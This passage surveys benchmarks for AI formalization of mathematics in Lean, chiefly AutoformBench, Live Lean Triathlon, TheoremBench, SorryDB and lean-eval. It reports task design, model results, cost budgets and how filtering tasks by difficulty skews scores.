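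## AutoformBench and Live Lean Triathlon: tasks that require building supporting theory

Most benchmark items are isolated statements about objects that Mathlib already defines. But formalizing a theorem from a graduate textbook in Lean often requires first writing missing definitions and proving basic facts about them, which can take much longer than the final proof. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *AutoformBench* that success on isolated statements is weak evidence that an AI system can formalize advanced mathematics.

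The difference is partly one of degree, because proofs of hard competition problems can also run to hundreds of lines. But those problems rarely test the separate skill of choosing definitions, and poor definitions make later proofs harder.

An extreme example is a task on lean-eval, Lean's own leaderboard, about the Jacobian of a curve. The Jacobian is a geometric object with a group structure that mathematicians attach to a smooth curve. The task leaves blank the definitions of the Jacobian and the curve's genus, and the map from the curve to its Jacobian. A solver has to supply all three and prove that they have the right properties. The hardest property to fake is that every suitable map from the curve to an object of this kind passes through the Jacobian in exactly one way. If a solver defined every Jacobian as a single point, the other properties would be easy to prove, but this one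 would be false for most curves.

### How AutoformBench works

AutoformBench, which Meta released in November 2026, is less extreme because it supplies the definitions needed to state each theorem. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT course notes, and cover subjects from elliptic curves to high-dimensional statistics. Experts with at least a PhD wrote the Lean statements. A second expert reviewed each statement, and Arnal and colleagues also reviewed each one with the help of AI models.

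This care matters because even good textbooks contain errors. One source omits two factors of ½ from its formula for the minimum of a certain kind of function F on the subsets of a finite set. If the set has one element and F is 0 for the empty subset and −1 for the full set, the minimum is −1, but the printed formula gives −2. The Lean statement uses the corrected formula, so it follows the textbook author's intent rather than the printed text.

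The 341 tasks contain 1,155 proof obligations, which are statements whose proofs the experts left blank. 230 tasks have only one, and the largest has 59. A system gets credit for a task only if it proves every obligation in it.

The system receives the relevant textbook passage, including the informal proof. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib, but has no internet access. Comparator and the independent kernel nanoda check the result. Each run has a limit of $200. If a model reports failure before spending $20, the test program normally prompts it to continue.

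Arnal and colleagues looked for theorems that Mathlib doesn't cover directly but that are close enough to its contents for a system to make progress. The score therefore reflects performance on textbook theorems just beyond what one version of Mathlib covers. The benchmark leaves out subjects that would need years of groundwork in Lean.

### What the models solved and built

The table shows the results for nine models. The third column counts only the tasks that a model solved before it first reported failure. The last column gives the median ratio of a model's cost to that of the cheapest model on the same task, across the 129 tasks that all nine models solved.

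| Model | Solved (of 341) | Solved before first reporting failure | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 269 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 211 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 184 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 141 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 138 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 162 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 146 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 9.7 |

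At least one of the nine models solved 282 of the tasks, and none solved the other 59. Astra solved all but one of those 282, including 66 that no other model solved. Mostly the same tasks were hard for all the models. Some subjects were much harder than others, so a different mix of textbooks would have changed every score. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks on high-dimensional statistics, while Astra solved only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves.

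Astra's solutions support the claim that these tasks involve building theory. Supporting definitions and lemmas make up 94% of the code that its final proofs depend on. The share is 93.4% for tasks with a single obligation. The median solution has 300 lines of such code and 24 supporting declarations.

The 94% figure partly reflects programming style, because a solver can move steps from the main proof into lemmas without changing the mathematics. The fact that 73% of the solutions introduce new definitions is better evidence that the tasks require supporting theory. Fewer models solved the tasks on which Astra wrote more code (correlation −0.84), although deep theorems would probably need long proofs even if Mathlib had all the right definitions.

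The informal proofs made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without. For both models, at least part of this comparison used lower settings than those in the table. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small difference to the models' strong knowledge of mathematics. The textbooks are freely available online, so the models may also have read these proofs in training. Sometimes the textbook was a hindrance. On one theorem about matrices, Opus followed the book's approach and lost an essential condition, but without the book it found a proof better suited to Lean.

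### Why a budget is a better measure than pass@k

Pass@k is a poor fit for these tasks because it counts a whole run as one attempt, even though a run contains many smaller attempts. In tests on 72 of the tasks, a typical Gemini run tried out code in Lean about 106 times and compiled the full solution 69 times.

Models solved far fewer tasks without these checks. On the 230 tasks with one obligation, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.9% and Gemini 64.3% under normal conditions, but only 2.6% and 1.3% when they had to give a single answer without tools or feedback. Running Lean mattered far more than searching Mathlib. On the 72-task panel, Sol solved 43 or 44 tasks per run with all its tools and 44 without the search tool, but only 4 when it could neither test code nor compile.

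Repeating whole runs, as a higher k would require, helped little. Sol and Gemini each got the same result in all three runs on 69 of the 72 tasks. Sol solved 45 tasks in at least one run, one more than in its best single run, at about three times the cost.

Arnal and colleagues therefore report how many tasks each model solves within a given budget per task. This measures something users care about and leaves each system free to divide its effort in any way. It also shows differences that a single score hides. DeepSeek was the cheapest model on 85 of the 129 shared tasks, while Astra needed the fewest turns (a turn is one response and the tool calls it makes) on 109, so which model looks more efficient depends on whether the budget is in dollars or turns.

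One problem with dollar budgets is that companies can change their prices without changing their models, so it helps that Arnal and colleagues also report turns and tokens. The results also depend on the settings, since Sol solved only 114 tasks with medium reasoning effort, instead of 201.

The $200 limit ended only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs. In the rest, the model stopped by itself, so a larger budget would probably have helped little unless something made the models continue. The instruction to keep working did this, and without it DeepSeek and Gemini would have fallen from fifth and sixth place to the bottom two. AutoformBench therefore partly measures persistence, which depends on the test program as well as the model.

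### Live Lean Triathlon: the same theorem with different amounts of help

Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, vary the amount of help more systematically. Their benchmark has 110 theorems, and a system can receive:

- only the Lean statement and the definitions it needs
- the statement and a sketch, which lists intermediate lemmas in Lean without their proofs
- the statement and an informal proof

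The theorems mostly come from Wikipedia, and Cao and colleagues preferred ones without a Lean proof online. The benchmark therefore represents well-known theorems that the Lean community hadn't yet formalized, which are probably harder on average than well-known theorems in general. Only 41 of the 110 have complete Lean proofs in the benchmark's files.

On a subset of 20 theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 8 (40%) from the bare statement and 14 (70%) when given either a sketch or an informal proof. It was faster and cost less with the sketch than with the informal proof. With so few problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 22–61% and 48–85%.

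The intervals overlap, but both conditions used the same theorems, which makes the comparison somewhat stronger. If the help led to six new successes and no new failures, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it led to eight new successes and two new failures, the figure would be 11%. The benefit is likely, but its size is very unclear.

DeepSeek v4 Pro's results suggest that 40% may not be the limit of what models can do alone. It did about as well as Claude with help, and from the bare statement it solved more theorems than Claude did with a sketch. Cao and colleagues explain that Claude works quickly but stops early, while DeepSeek searches slowly and keeps going. If so, the help may have partly made up for Claude stopping early.

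The informal proofs seem to have helped Claude here more than the textbooks helped Opus 5 in AutoformBench. One possible reason is that Cao and colleagues, unlike textbook authors, rewrote their proofs after watching an AI agent try to use them, splitting difficult arguments into explicit lemmas.

Cao and colleagues chose the 20 theorems from the 110 to cover a range of difficulty rather than at random. They used ratings from AI models, including the Claude model they then tested. The lengths of the Lean files suggest that 14 of the 20 have complete proofs, a much higher share than in the full set. The subset may therefore be easier than the full benchmark.

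Cao and colleagues plan to add 20 theorems to the benchmark every six months without removing old ones, so after two years 110 of its 190 theorems would be from the original set. A tester worried about contamination could use only the newest 20, but the confidence intervals would then be as wide as those above.

### TheoremBench: supporting lemmas as assumptions

Studying the role of supporting theory takes less work when the theorems already have Lean proofs. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) takes classical theorems from existing Lean files and presents each in two versions, one with only the final statement and one that adds lemmas from the original proof as assumptions.

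One example concerns the Sylow subgroups of a finite group, which are its largest subgroups whose size is a power of a given prime. The task is to prove that the number of these subgroups divides the index of any one of them, P, where the index is the size of the whole group divided by the size of the subgroup. The added lemma is that this number equals the index of a certain subgroup that contains P. Only one easy step remains, because the index of a subgroup always divides the index of any subgroup inside it.

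With 64 attempts per theorem, the lemmas raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate from 5.3% to 26.3%. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B improved from 5.3% to 12.3% and Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B from 5.3% to 7.0%, while an older Goedel prover stayed at 3.5%. These percentages fit a set of 57 theorems, which would mean DeepSeek's prover went from solving 3 to solving 15. So finding the right lemmas was a large part of the difficulty for DeepSeek's prover, but the other provers often failed even with them.

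All four models are small, so the results may not apply to the much stronger systems in AutoformBench. TheoremBench includes only theorems that somebody has already formalized, the opposite of Live Lean Triathlon's selection rule, so it shares the contamination risk of benchmarks extracted from libraries. If turning a lemma into an assumption dropped one of the lemma's conditions, the assumption could also be false and the theorem trivial to prove.

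### SorryDB: what people left unfinished

Lean projects are a source of new tasks because contributors often state a theorem or outline its proof and mark the missing parts with `sorry`. In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 projects. Unlike theorems from finished libraries, most of these gaps have no published Lean proof that a model could have memorized.

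Letson and colleagues tested systems on 1,000 recent gaps, chosen to include as many projects as possible. The best system solved 30.3%, and all the systems together solved 35.7%. The results are further evidence for measuring total effort instead of independent attempts. Gemini Flash 3 solved 20.5% with 32 independent attempts, but 27.9% with at most 16 attempts when it could see Lean's error messages.

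SorryDB's tasks are set within a theory that other people have built. The system sees the project's definitions, but the checker doesn't let it add lemmas outside the proof or import more files. Letson and colleagues say they could easily lift this restriction, which would bring the tasks closer to real formalization work.

Even when a task requires no new definitions, using unfamiliar ones can be hard. One gap, in a project on Brownian motion, requires a proof that if a path is continuous from the right and has limits from the left, then its squared norm has both properties too. Gemini solved this by looking up the project's definition and proving the two properties directly. When it also had a tool for searching Mathlib, it kept looking for a ready-made lemma and failed.

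A gap usually remains because nobody has had the time or ability to fill it, so the sample probably leaves out much of the easy work that contributors finish right away. However, 216 of the 1,000 gaps come from teaching materials, where authors often leave exercises blank on purpose. Some gaps may also be impossible to fill because a contributor outlined a proof that doesn't work. Letson and colleagues don't know how many, so the highest possible score is unknown.

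SorryDB plans a new snapshot every six months and expects the tasks to become harder as mathematicians use better provers to fill the easy gaps. This should keep the benchmark from becoming saturated, but comparing scores across snapshots requires rerunning the older systems, as with miniCTX.

### lean-eval and selection by difficulty

The lean-eval organizers select more directly for difficulty. They want theorems that are easy to state with Mathlib's definitions and usually have a known informal proof, but were mostly beyond publicly available models when the benchmark began. According to Lean's introduction to the leaderboard, they typically drop a problem if Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, can solve it in a single query, which they acknowledge puts Aristotle at a disadvantage.

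AutoformBench's results show how large such a disadvantage can be. Sol and Gemini both solved 173 tasks, Sol alone solved 28, Gemini alone solved 6, and both failed on 134. The table shows what their scores would have been if the builders had first removed every task that one of the models could solve.

| Tasks kept | Number | Sol's score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 341 | 59% | 52% |
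| Only those that Gemini failed | 162 | 17% | 0% |
| Only those that Sol failed | 140 | 0% | 4% |

Using Sol as the filter would make the weaker model look better. The effect on lean-eval is smaller because Aristotle can still solve problems with more than one query, but Aristotle's leaderboard rank is not a fair measure of its ability.

Filtering by difficulty also raises the proportion of flawed statements. Suppose 2% of proposed statements are unprovable and the filter removes 60% of the others. No prover can solve the unprovable statements, so they all remain, and their share rises to about 5%. Expert review is therefore especially important for a benchmark built this way.

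Provers soon solved some of the difficult problems. On June 1, 2026, Seed Prover led with 45 solved problems, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By November 23, Axiom Prover had solved 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a recent result of Wang and Zahl. The benchmark grew between these dates, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

The lean-eval leaderboard has no common budget, and teams can prepare as much as they like. One team, Humanfia, combines Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and starts some runs with notes, research papers and Lean lemmas of its own. According to *Lean Eval*, the project's documentation, solutions can also import certain libraries besides Mathlib. Humanfia's solution to the Hopf problem, for example, builds on the HopfProblem module in one of these libraries. A place on the leaderboard shows what a team could prove with all the resources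 available to it, including theory that others had already built.
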